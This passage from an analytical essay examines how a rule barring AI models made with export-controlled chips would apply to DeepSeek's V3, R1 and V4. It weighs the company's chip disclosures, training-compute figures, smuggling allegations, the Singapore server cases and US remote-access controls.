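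The evidence in the letter is weaker than that headline suggests. Moolenaar quotes two passages from Nvidia's records, one about an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and one giving the figure of 2.788 million H800 hours. Both appear word for word in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which has been public since December 2024. Nvidia's employees may have copied them from there, in which case the records are not independent evidence of the chip-hours and do not show who did the co-designing. Moolenaar gives no dates for the help and does not describe it.

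He also does not allege that the help was illegal. DeepSeek was not on any American blacklist at the time, and he writes that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial partner. Both versions of a made-with rule apply only to chips, so neither would cover engineering advice. Drafters could add advice as another controlled input, but it would be even harder to trace than chips.

The letter is more useful for showing where an enforcer could look. DeepSeek is in China and can ignore questions from Washington, but Nvidia is an American company and handed over documents when Congress asked. Moolenaar cites no sales records, but Nvidia must have them, and they should show what it delivered and when for the chips it sold directly. They would be less help with chips that went through distributors or changed hands afterwards.

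Moolenaar also asked the department to propose restrictions on the use of Chinese models in the United States. He based this request on a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A restriction on those grounds would regulate a model's behavior rather than the chips used to train it.

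### Would a made-with rule have caught V3?

DeepSeek's disclosures cover three of the five facts that an enforcer would have to establish: the type of chip, its link to V3 and the amount of use. Under a made-with rule, an enforcer could reasonably accept them, because a company has little reason to make a false admission. But DeepSeek wrote its report when no such rule existed. A developer that expected one would have good reason to say nothing about its chips, and the public would learn much less than it does now about how companies train large models.

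The legal status of the chips is harder to establish. Without a licence, DeepSeek could lawfully have received H800s only until October or November 2023. The 57-day training run must have taken place in 2024, when the H800 was already a controlled chip, because V3 reuses design features that DeepSeek had proved in V2, a 2024 model, and V3 came out that December.

If China were a non-party, whether the chip-list version barred V3 would depend on which date the drafters used to apply the list. If they used the date of sale, the rule would allow V3 as long as DeepSeek had bought its chips before they were listed. The rule would bar V3 under either the date of training or the date the model was imported, however early DeepSeek had bought the chips. But with the import date, a finished model's status could also change whenever the list did. A model trained on H20s would have been admissible in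 March 2025, barred in May after the United States halted exports of that chip, and admissible again by late summer.

Whether training DeepSeek-V3 breached the controls depends on what they prohibit. They require a licence for exports to China, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). They do not require one for using a chip already in a company's own data centre. A company that received H800s in the summer of 2023 could therefore train on them in 2024 without breaching the controls. But a company would have needed a licence to buy the same chips second-hand in Shanghai in 2024, even though they had entered China lawfully.

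| How DeepSeek got its H800s | Chip-list version, by date of sale | Chip-list version, by date of training or import | Breach version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered before a licence was required | Admitted | Barred | Admitted |
| Ordered before, delivered after, no licence | Depends on the meaning of "sale" | Barred | Barred |
| Bought after, abroad or from an owner in China, no licence | Barred | Barred | Barred |
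| Bought after, with a licence | Barred | Barred | Admitted |

The first row seems the most likely for V3, because H800s were on open sale in China in 2023 and DeepSeek named them without apparent concern. This is only an inference, and a dated delivery note would be much better evidence. If the receiving state presumed a breach and left the developer to rebut it, as the American tax on CFC goods does with its standard estimates, DeepSeek might be able to clear V3 with a few invoices. No document could clear V3 under the version of the rule that applies the chip list in force on the date of training.

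### Chips bought before a ban

V3 was probably trained after a ban on chips bought before it, and any new rule would have to deal with models like this. Exempting such chips seems fair to the buyer, who broke no rule, but it gives everyone a reason to stockpile. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for short notice, explaining in its 2023 text that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. It allowed 30 days in 2023, and less for Nvidia's main chips. A treaty could hardly take effect so fast. The Montreal Protocol's ban on importing CFCs from non-parties began more than two years after the treaty was agreed.

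A stock of exempt chips can also support a lot of training. At the speed of V3's run, 2,048 H800s could repeat its pre-training more than six times a year for as long as the chips lasted.

American practice offers two partial precedents. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that foreign nationals who had lawfully received controlled technology or source code before the new rule did not need a licence for what they already had. It reasoned in its *FAQs for Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) that people keep the knowledge they have acquired. This reasoning does not carry over well to chips, because an owner can switch a chip off. A closer precedent came in May 2026, when BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences for advanced chips but let genuine data-centre operators that already had such chips keep using them "until further notice", as Mondaq reports.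 That guidance does not apply to DeepSeek's cluster in particular, but it shows BIS tolerating the use of existing chips for the time being without granting a permanent right to use them.

Drafters could do the same and exempt old chips for a fixed period, perhaps two or three years, but they would still need a way to tell old chips from new ones. A developer with 2,000 exempt H800s could add 2,000 smuggled ones and claim it had trained everything on the first batch, and no one could disprove this by examining the resulting model. The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would help if owners had to enter their chips' serial numbers when the ban began, since any unlisted chip would then count as new. Owners in a non-party would have to cooperate, but they would have an incentive to do so because they could claim the exemption only by registering.

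### What V3 implies for chip controls

A made-with rule is meant to protect chip controls, so it is worth having only if those controls hold developers back. Many people took V3 as evidence that they do not. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of 2024. It had trained V3 on 2,048 chips when the largest companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. Zhao and colleagues estimate that V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights on every token. If good engineering can make up for missing chips, restricting chips achieves little. Moolenaar, who supports the controls, makes a version of this argument in his letter. He complains that DeepSeek got near-frontier performance out of H800s and so undermined the bottleneck that the controls were meant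 to create, and he concludes that the government should enforce the controls more strictly.

The H800 is a poor example of a weak chip, however, because Nvidia had slowed its links to other chips but left its speed at AI arithmetic unchanged. V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limit on link speed was a mistake, but BIS had reached that conclusion and removed the limit more than a year before V3 came out. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence of what it could have done with a chip that was also slow at arithmetic.

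DeepSeek's own staff describe chips as a constraint. Zhao and colleagues, who include the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, write that V3's network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They do not say which policies they mean or how many chips the company would otherwise have bought, which may be fewer than the network's maximum. Still, the passage suggests they did not think software had made more chips unnecessary.

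Efficiency also helps developers with plenty of chips. DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company with ten times the hardware could use them to train a larger model or run more experiments. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the controls are for. Better methods will eventually defeat controls meant to keep a certain level of capability out of reach, because developers need fewer chips each year to reach that level. Controls meant to preserve a lead can keep working while everyone becomes more efficient, provided that extra chips still add capability.

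A Chinese developer may keep pace despite the controls because of better engineering or because it obtained more advanced chips than the controls were supposed to allow. A made-with rule is aimed at the use of such chips and would do little about better engineering. DeepSeek's disclosures about V3 are among the best evidence for the engineering explanation, but they cover only one of its models and only the chips the company chose to name.

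## DeepSeek-R1: which of a company's chips made which model

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, and it has disclosed which chips it used. But during 2025 several people claimed that the company also had thousands of Hopper chips it had not disclosed, some of them smuggled. Even if they were right, an enforcer would still have to show that DeepSeek used some of those chips to make R1.

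### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying what hardware it had used. It described the hardware eight months later in a peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which has a long supplement.

The work began with V3's base model, which had been through pre-training but not post-training. From it DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and software scored each one for reaching the right result in the right format. The software then compared the answers with each other:

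advantage = (answer's score − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. After 10,400 rounds, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

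R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so for R1, DeepSeek started again from V3's base model. It trained that model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's solutions, tidied up by people and V3, and then applied reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 worked answers. DeepSeek added some 200,000 other examples, many of them reused from V3, trained on the combined set, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1's weights therefore came from V3's base model, and R1-Zero supplied only text.

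The supplement gives the chip-hours for everything after the base model. Adding the hours DeepSeek reported for V3's base model gives a total for R1:

| Work | H800 hours | Share of total | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's base model | 2,783,000 | 95.0% | $5.566 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.4% | $0.202 million |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | 0.2% | $0.010 million |
| R1's own training | 41,000 | 1.4% | $0.082 million |
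| Total | 2,930,000 | 100% | $5.860 million |

Many headlines gave the cost of R1 as $294,000, the sum of the last three items. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this was in addition to roughly $6 million for the base model.

The figures are consistent with each other. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1, which comes to 101,376 and 40,960 chip-hours. The hours also look sufficient for the work. R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of its 10,400 rounds, or 5.3 million in all. If they averaged 6,000 tokens, about the length of the mathematics examples DeepSeek collected later, generating and training on them took roughly 9.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Each chip would have needed to sustain less than 3% of its peak speed. Reinforcement learning runs chips far below their peak because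 the model generates its answers one token at a time, but 3% is low enough to allow for that.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint version of the paper, says the company also used a second type of chip, the A100, to prepare for experiments with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. A Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, described this as the first time the company had acknowledged owning A100s.

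This admission matters more than it may seem to under the breach version of a made-with rule. DeepSeek did not exist in October 2022, when the controls on A100s began, so it must have got any A100s it has after that. They may well have come from the hedge fund High-Flyer, which could have bought them lawfully before the controls. But the controls also cover transfers within China. An enforcer would have to decide whether High-Flyer had transferred the chips to DeepSeek, which has the same founder, or had only let DeepSeek use its machines.

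### Where a controlled chip could have contributed

Anyone drafting a rule would have to decide which kinds of work count as making a model. R1 involved at least five kinds, and DeepSeek could have used different chips for each.

If the rule counts the base model, R1's status depends mostly on V3's, which depends on when DeepSeek bought its H800s. The same applies to any model that another company builds on V3, even if that company has never owned a controlled chip. If the rule excludes the base model, it misses 95% of the computing used to make R1. A developer could then pre-train a model on smuggled chips, train it for twelve more days on lawful ones, and present it as lawfully trained.

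DeepSeek's own experiments support counting the base model's training. The company first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but these models made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked only with larger models, so R1's reasoning depended on the expensive base model as well as the cheap training that followed.

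**Exploratory and failed runs.** Besides the small models, DeepSeek experimented with models of 32 billion and 230 billion parameters. It also tried training a separate model to grade each step of an answer, and searching through possible answers the way game-playing programs search through moves, but gave up both methods. The cost table has no entry for any of this work, and apart from the A100s, DeepSeek doesn't say which chips it used.

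If exploratory runs count, the A100s alone could bring R1 under a chip-list version that applies the list in force at the time of training. It would also be hard to limit which other models are covered, because DeepSeek learned from its failures and presumably used the lessons in every later model, so one experiment on a forbidden chip could bring all of them under the control. But if exploratory runs do not count, a developer can run all its experiments on smuggled chips and then use the successful recipe once on lawful ones. R1's own training took only 41,000 chip-hours, so the lawful cluster would not have to be large.

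DeepSeek reports 5,000 chip-hours for creating R1's training examples. Making R1-Zero, which supplied the solutions that started the process, took another 101,000. An older model, V2.5, wrote programs to test answers to coding problems, and V3 judged some of the other answers. V3 in turn depended on the R1 series, because DeepSeek had used an early model from that series in V3's post-training.

A rule that counted every model whose text went into the training data would have no natural stopping point. DeepSeek writes that V3's pre-training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that it did not add them deliberately. Taken literally, the rule would still make OpenAI's chips part of V3's history.

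But ignoring generated data would leave a large gap. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason by applying reinforcement learning directly for more than 10,000 rounds, it scored 47.0% on AIME, while a model of the same size trained on examples produced with R1 scored 72.6%. A company could therefore train a strong model on smuggled chips, keep it private, and use it to generate training examples for a weaker model that it trains lawfully. Drafters could reasonably count text that a developer deliberately generates with its own models and leave out text it happens to collect from the web. That would cover R1-Zero but not OpenAI's models.

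Any made-with rule would count R1's final training run, which used 512 H800s for 80 hours. A rule that counted only that run would be easy to satisfy. The run was short and used a quarter as many chips as V3's, so a developer with a large stock of illegal chips would need only 64 legal eight-chip servers for it.

**Serving users.** Answering customers' questions does not change a model's weights. If serving counted as making the model, the same weights could be lawful on one company's computers and unlawful on another's, because anyone can run R1 on whatever chips they have. A state that objects to a service running on smuggled chips would do better to restrict the service.

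Serving users still helps a developer make later models. DeepSeek drew some of the prompts for R1's training from users who had agreed to share their data. More importantly, chips that serve customers free other chips for training. Suppose a company has 3,000 lawful H800s and needs 2,000 of them to serve its users. With the remaining 1,000, a training run the size of V3's takes 116 days. If the company moves its users onto 2,000 smuggled chips, it can train on all 3,000 lawful ones and finish in 39 days. The smuggled chips let the company finish the model eleven weeks earlier, even though none of them was used to train it.

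### The claims about DeepSeek's other Hopper chips

The best-known claim came from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who said within days of R1's release that he believed DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*). He offered no documents. Scale AI sold its services to American developers, so he was well placed to hear industry gossip, but he also had a commercial interest in the race with China.

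SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a more detailed estimate at the end of January 2025. It also put the total at about 50,000 chips but stressed that they were not all H100s. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared roughly 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and a larger number of H20s. The mix matters for a breach rule because Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s and H20s to China for a time. On this estimate, only the H100s, about a fifth of the total, were of a type that Nvidia could never have sold there without a licence. SemiAnalysis did not publish purchase records, so outsiders cannot check the split.

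*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were by then restricted from export to China. The restricted chips included H800s, which DeepSeek could have bought lawfully two years earlier. The committee relied on outside estimates for its numbers, so the report adds little independent support for them.

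In June, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls took effect, according to CTV News. This is the most serious of the claims because it concerns controlled chips allegedly obtained after the ban. The officials may also have had intelligence that analysts lacked, but they gave Reuters no figure and published no evidence.

Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. In September, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia added that it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions took effect. This supports the most favourable reading of V3's history. Nvidia should know when it delivered its products, but it had an obvious interest in giving this answer and might not know about chips that DeepSeek had bought from someone else.

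The officials and Nvidia do not necessarily contradict each other, because the officials described the chips DeepSeek had access to and Nvidia described the chips DeepSeek had used. Both statements would be true if DeepSeek had trained R1 on H800s and used smuggled H100s for other work.

DeepSeek's fullest public statement on which chips it used is the *Nature* paper, which names H800s and A100s and does not discuss H100s. Peer review makes the paper's account of R1 somewhat more credible, because referees can question inconsistent figures. But referees do not inspect data centres or invoices, and the paper was not meant to list all the company's chips.

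### The Singapore server case

Court cases in Singapore may produce better evidence about chip smuggling, though perhaps not about DeepSeek. In February 2025, a month after R1's release, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud over purchases of computer servers. An anonymous tip had prompted the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from the American companies Dell and Super Micro, "possibly embedded with Nvidia AI chips", had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Investigators suspected that Malaysia was not the final destination.

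Prosecutors charged a fourth person in April 2026 and four companies in July, by which time the authorities had seized assets worth S$56 million. On 13 November 2026 they charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. Police allege that the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International, one of the firms already charged, and that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud. The purchases took place between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026).

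Those dates overlap with R1's development, and 917 servers is about 14 times the number DeepSeek needed for R1-Zero and R1. Journalists have often mentioned the case alongside DeepSeek for this reason. But the reported charges contain no mention of DeepSeek or of where the servers ended up.

The accused allegedly lied to suppliers about who would use the servers, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). The charges do not concern American export controls, and none of the first four defendants had entered a plea by July. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it prosecutes companies that use fraud to get around them. A treaty could remove this difficulty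 among its members, because each would have agreed to the controls and could make breaking them an offence.

Convictions would establish that particular people lied to get particular servers. To apply a made-with rule, an enforcer would also need to know which chips were in the servers, whether they reached DeepSeek, and what DeepSeek did with them. That evidence would be in Malaysia or China, or with whoever bought the servers next. Nvidia's sales figures would be a poor guide to where its chips went. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue. The rest of Nvidia's billings to businesses in Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

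### From a company's stock to a particular model

Even if an enforcer proved that DeepSeek had held 10,000 smuggled H100s in January 2025, DeepSeek could answer that it had used them to serve customers, to work on models it never released, or to run High-Flyer's trading software. The enforcer could not refute this with the H100s' serial numbers or purchase papers. R1's weights would not help either, because the hardware fingerprint does not distinguish an H100 from an H800.

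An enforcer might instead calculate whether a company's lawful chips could have trained a model in the time available. If not, the company must have used others. DeepSeek passes this test for R1. All the work after the base model took 147,000 chip-hours, which the 2,048 H800s used for V3 could have completed in three days. DeepSeek may have had H100s, but it did not need them to make R1 in the way it describes. The test would be more useful against a developer whose models were too large for its known chips, though that developer could still say it had rented the additional chips.

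A count of smuggled chips can at least set an upper bound on how much they contributed to a model. If a company received 1,000 of them 30 days before it finished the model, they supplied between zero and 720,000 chip-hours. The upper figure would be about a quarter of the total for a model like R1.

### A minimum share of computing

Drafters could make the rule apply only when controlled chips did more than a set share of the computing. This would protect a developer that ran one experiment on the wrong machine. It would also soften a rule that counts exploratory work, since DeepSeek's preparations on A100s would probably fall below any sensible threshold. Drafters should measure the share in operations rather than chip-hours, because an A100 is much slower than an H800.

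Whether R1 passes depends heavily on the threshold. At 10%, R1 would have passed even if DeepSeek had done everything after V3's base model on smuggled chips, because all of that work came to 5% of the computing. At 3%, it would pass only if R1-Zero was not counted. Yet that 5% greatly improved the model's abilities. V3, with its ordinary post-training, scored 39.2% on AIME, while R1 scored 79.8%.

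A percentage also favours large developers. Five per cent of a project ten times the size of R1 is almost 1.5 million chip-hours, more than half of what V3's pre-training took. Drafters could fix both problems by adding an absolute limit, or by setting a separate minimum for each stage of training, so that a developer could not offset illegal post-training with a huge lawful base model.

The problem of proof is much harder to fix. To calculate a share, an enforcer needs to know how many hours each type of chip spent on each job, and only the developer's logs record this. With a minimum, showing that a smuggled chip was used at all is no longer enough. A company that has both legal and smuggled chips can also stay below the minimum by using the smuggled ones for work the rule doesn't cover, and still get nearly the full benefit of having them.

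### A presumption against the whole company

Alternatively, once a competent authority finds that a company has obtained controlled chips illegally, the receiving state could presume that the company used them for all its models unless the company proves otherwise. This would address the problem of interchangeable chips, because a company could no longer gain by moving its users onto the smuggled ones. It would also put the burden of proof on the only party with the logs, and give every developer a reason to keep good records.

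The presumption should, however, cover only models finished after the first illegal delivery, and the authority should have to establish that date. If DeepSeek had first bought smuggled chips in March 2025, for example, they could not have helped to make R1, which was already public. For later models, the company would have to prove from its own records that it had not used the illegal chips. The IRS's experience with letters from factories suggests that some of these records would be worthless, and genuine logs might look much the same as forged ones.

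It is also unclear which company should bear the presumption. The US government took a related company-wide measure on 23 November 2026, when it put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on its trade blacklist over allegations that it had diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Such a blacklist restricts what others may sell to a company. It does not affect models already trained on the company's chips, which a cloud company's customers would normally have trained. One of the men charged in Singapore allegedly helped to build a network that supplied computing to Chinese customers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026). A presumption against the owner of smuggled chips would miss customers like these. If it extended to them, it would catch some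 who did not know how their supplier had obtained its hardware.

A presumption of this kind would not have stopped R1 in January 2025, because no authority had made a public finding against DeepSeek. The officials' statement in June would not have been enough either, unless the rule let a state act on undisclosed evidence, which would make the rule easy to abuse. On the public record, R1's treatment therefore depends on the H800s used to train V3's base model, with some doubt about the A100s. The breach version of the rule would probably have allowed R1. A chip-list version tied to the date of training would have barred it, based on DeepSeek's own disclosures.

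## DeepSeek-V4: the Blackwell allegations and the routes to the chips

DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 and R1. It did not do so for V4, and anonymous sources allege that it trained the model on Blackwells. If they are right, the date of purchase, which was important for V3, hardly matters for V4, because Nvidia has never been free to sell Blackwells to a Chinese company without a licence. But DeepSeek could have got access to Blackwells in several ways, some of them probably lawful at the time.

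### The allegations

In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the site's unnamed sources said that the servers were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell the chips, that companies that develop server equipment inspected them there, and that the servers were then dismantled and shipped to China.

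Nvidia answered that it had seen no evidence of data centres built to deceive it and then moved to another country. It called such smuggling far-fetched but promised to pursue any tip. It did not deny that DeepSeek had the chips. Nvidia and the server makers can check that a delivery arrived, but the alleged smuggling took place after those checks. An inspection shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit, and the original sales records could have looked lawful.

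Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that a senior Trump administration official repeated the main claim on 23 February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China. The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

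Reuters presented the statement as the US government's confirmation of the earlier story. The statement adds a location, and the official may have seen intelligence that reporters had not. But the two accounts may not be independent, because the official could have relied on the same people who spoke to The Information, or been one of them.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips before releasing the model. This makes the allegation harder to test, since weights without any trace of Blackwells would be as consistent with the official's account as with training on other chips.

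Reuters expected V4 as early as the following week, but DeepSeek did not release a preview until 24 April. DeepSeek could have trained the model further in those two months, on the same chips or others.

### V4's size and its unnamed chips

The company's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models with separate weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. DeepSeek pre-trained Pro on 33 trillion tokens and Flash on 32 trillion. The usual formula gives their training compute:

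V4-Pro: 6 × (4.9 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

V4-Flash: 6 × (1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (3.2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

V4-Pro therefore took about three times as much computing as V3, which puts it just under the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But the paper's sections on infrastructure and training do not give the type of chip, the number of chips or the hours they ran, so nobody can check whether V4-Pro's figures are consistent with each other, as V3's are.

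DeepSeek could have pre-trained both V4 models without Blackwells, using the 2,048 H800s on which it trained V3. At the speed of V3's run, pre-training would take about 9.9 million H800 hours, or 201 days on those chips, and sixteen months passed between the releases of V3 and V4. But DeepSeek would have had to keep the H800s free for more than six months of that time, while it also served users, ran experiments and trained other models, including V3.2. Blackwells would have made pre-training V4 much easier. A B200 does 16-bit arithmetic a little more than twice as fast as an H800, so 2,048 of them could have finished in about three months.

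The paper contains a few hints about hardware elsewhere. One of DeepSeek's programs uses "distributed shared memory", a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so the company must have written at least some of V4's software for Hopper or something newer. DeepSeek also trained V4's experts to work with 4-bit weights. This is weak evidence that it had Blackwells, which can do 4-bit arithmetic directly, while Hopper chips cannot. DeepSeek explains that 4-bit weights save memory and time when someone runs the finished model, and during training it converted the weights back to 8 bits so that it could keep using its existing software. Customers with Blackwells would benefit from 4-bit weights whatever chips DeepSeek had.

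Accounts of Huawei's part in V4 differ. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of release that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train the model. The technical paper supports only a narrower claim, that DeepSeek tested one of its methods for overlapping communication with calculation on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepSeek measured the speedup when running a model, and found a factor of 1.5 to 1.73 for ordinary work. Huawei said that its chips had done part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

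Huawei's version seems the most plausible, although the company had a strong incentive to advertise its role. Flash accounts for only a fifth of the two models' combined pre-training, so even if Huawei's chips did all of Flash's share, that would not explain how V4-Pro was trained. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He probably would not have described the company's plans that way if DeepSeek had already trained its largest model on Huawei hardware.

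DeepSeek gave Huawei access to V4 several weeks before the release and gave no early access to Nvidia or its American competitor AMD, as *DeepSeek Snubs Nvidia for Huawei* reports. But chip makers use early access to make sure a new model will run well for customers, so Huawei's access does not show which chips trained V4.

V4's post-training added more points at which controlled chips could have contributed. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, and used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model. The final model wrote answers, and its weights were adjusted to bring its next-token probabilities closer to those of the relevant teacher. The final weights therefore depend on what the teachers learned, though they contain none of the teachers' weights. If DeepSeek trained one teacher on smuggled chips and did everything else lawfully,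 a rule would have to specify whether that was enough to taint V4, as it would for R1-Zero's contribution to R1.

### Four routes to a Blackwell

The anonymous sources describe smuggling. A company in DeepSeek's position could also have used Blackwells that a Chinese-owned company kept abroad, rented them from a foreign data centre, or hired a contractor that had them. The chips would do the same calculations in each case, but their legal standing differs:

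| Route | US law while DeepSeek was developing V4 | US law in December 2026 | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China | Unlawful | Unlawful | Serial numbers of chips in China, shipping records |
| Held abroad by a Chinese-owned company | Licence required, with some doubt from May 2025 | Licence required; existing data centres have temporary relief | Ownership records, delivery papers, licences |
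| Rented from a foreign-owned data centre | No specific rule; legal status disputed | Supplier needs a licence for chips above a threshold | Cloud bills, user accounts, activity logs |
| Used by a contractor | Depends on the contractor's location and parent company | The same, and the remote-access rule may apply | Contracts, payments, records of files sent to DeepSeek |

Smuggling is legally the simplest case. US regulations prohibit sending a Blackwell to China without a licence, and they also prohibit anyone from using a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. If DeepSeek knew the chips had been smuggled, training on them would be a separate breach. With V3, by contrast, DeepSeek probably kept using chips it had bought lawfully.

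Nvidia played down smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" when B300s turned up in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That may be true, but a few thousand chips would be enough to train V4 and still be a tiny share of Nvidia's sales.

If a Chinese-owned company bought Blackwells for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, the chips would never have entered China. The seller would still have needed a licence because of the buyer's headquarters, but most of V4's development took place between May 2025 and May 2026, when that requirement was in some doubt. An enforcer would therefore need the delivery dates and proof of who owned the buyer, and shell companies can make ownership hard to trace.

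Renting was probably the safest choice legally. American export law mainly covers moving an item or transferring it to someone else, and a customer in China who logs in to a computer in another country does not obviously do either. BIS (2026) describes the aim of its remote-access rule as "further aligning" controls on remote access with those on shipments, which suggests there had been a gap. Whether earlier rentals were legal remains open to dispute, and DeepSeek released V4 almost seven months before the rule took effect.

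A contractor might train the whole model, or only run tests or generate training examples. If it did the work in China on smuggled Blackwells, the chips were illegal regardless of who owned them. If it was a foreign company working abroad, DeepSeek might never have used a controlled chip itself or known which chips the contractor had. A made-with rule would need to cover contractors' work, or developers could avoid the rule by paying others to do it.

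DeepSeek may also have used more than one route, so evidence of one would not rule out another. For instance, it could have rented Blackwells for experiments while it waited for smuggled ones to arrive, and then moved the work to Inner Mongolia.

### The new controls on remote access

The November 2026 rule requires whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips to get a licence if they know about the intended use. It does not forbid a Chinese company to rent computing. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" companies headquartered in China, and "for" seems to include a contractor that runs the training itself, though BIS may need to clarify this.

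According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also applies when a data centre that used to serve other customers transfers its chips or switches them to this use. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several buildings. The rule's threshold for total processing performance corresponds to about 330 B200s, which would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro at the efficiency of V3's run. The threshold therefore seems low enough to cover models of V4's size without affecting small customers.

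The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS added these countries because of the risk that someone would send the chips on to China, so the rule addresses smuggling as well as renting.

All this rests on an agency rule that BIS can revise, and the agency is taking comments until 19 January 2027. The Remote Access Security Act would put the government's power over remote access into statute. It was not law on 12 November 2026, when the chairmen of three House committees urged Congress to include it in the annual defence bill (Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved one in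 the Senate, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

### What investigators have established in the Megaspeed case

The inquiries into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026, suggest how hard it is to trace chips, even for American investigators who have had two years, subpoena powers and a supplier based in the United States.

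The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Justice Department had announced no charges by 1 December 2026. Singapore asked Washington for help in September 2025 and complained that it received little. The blacklisting is an official decision based on suspicion of diversion, not a court's finding that Megaspeed diverted particular chips.

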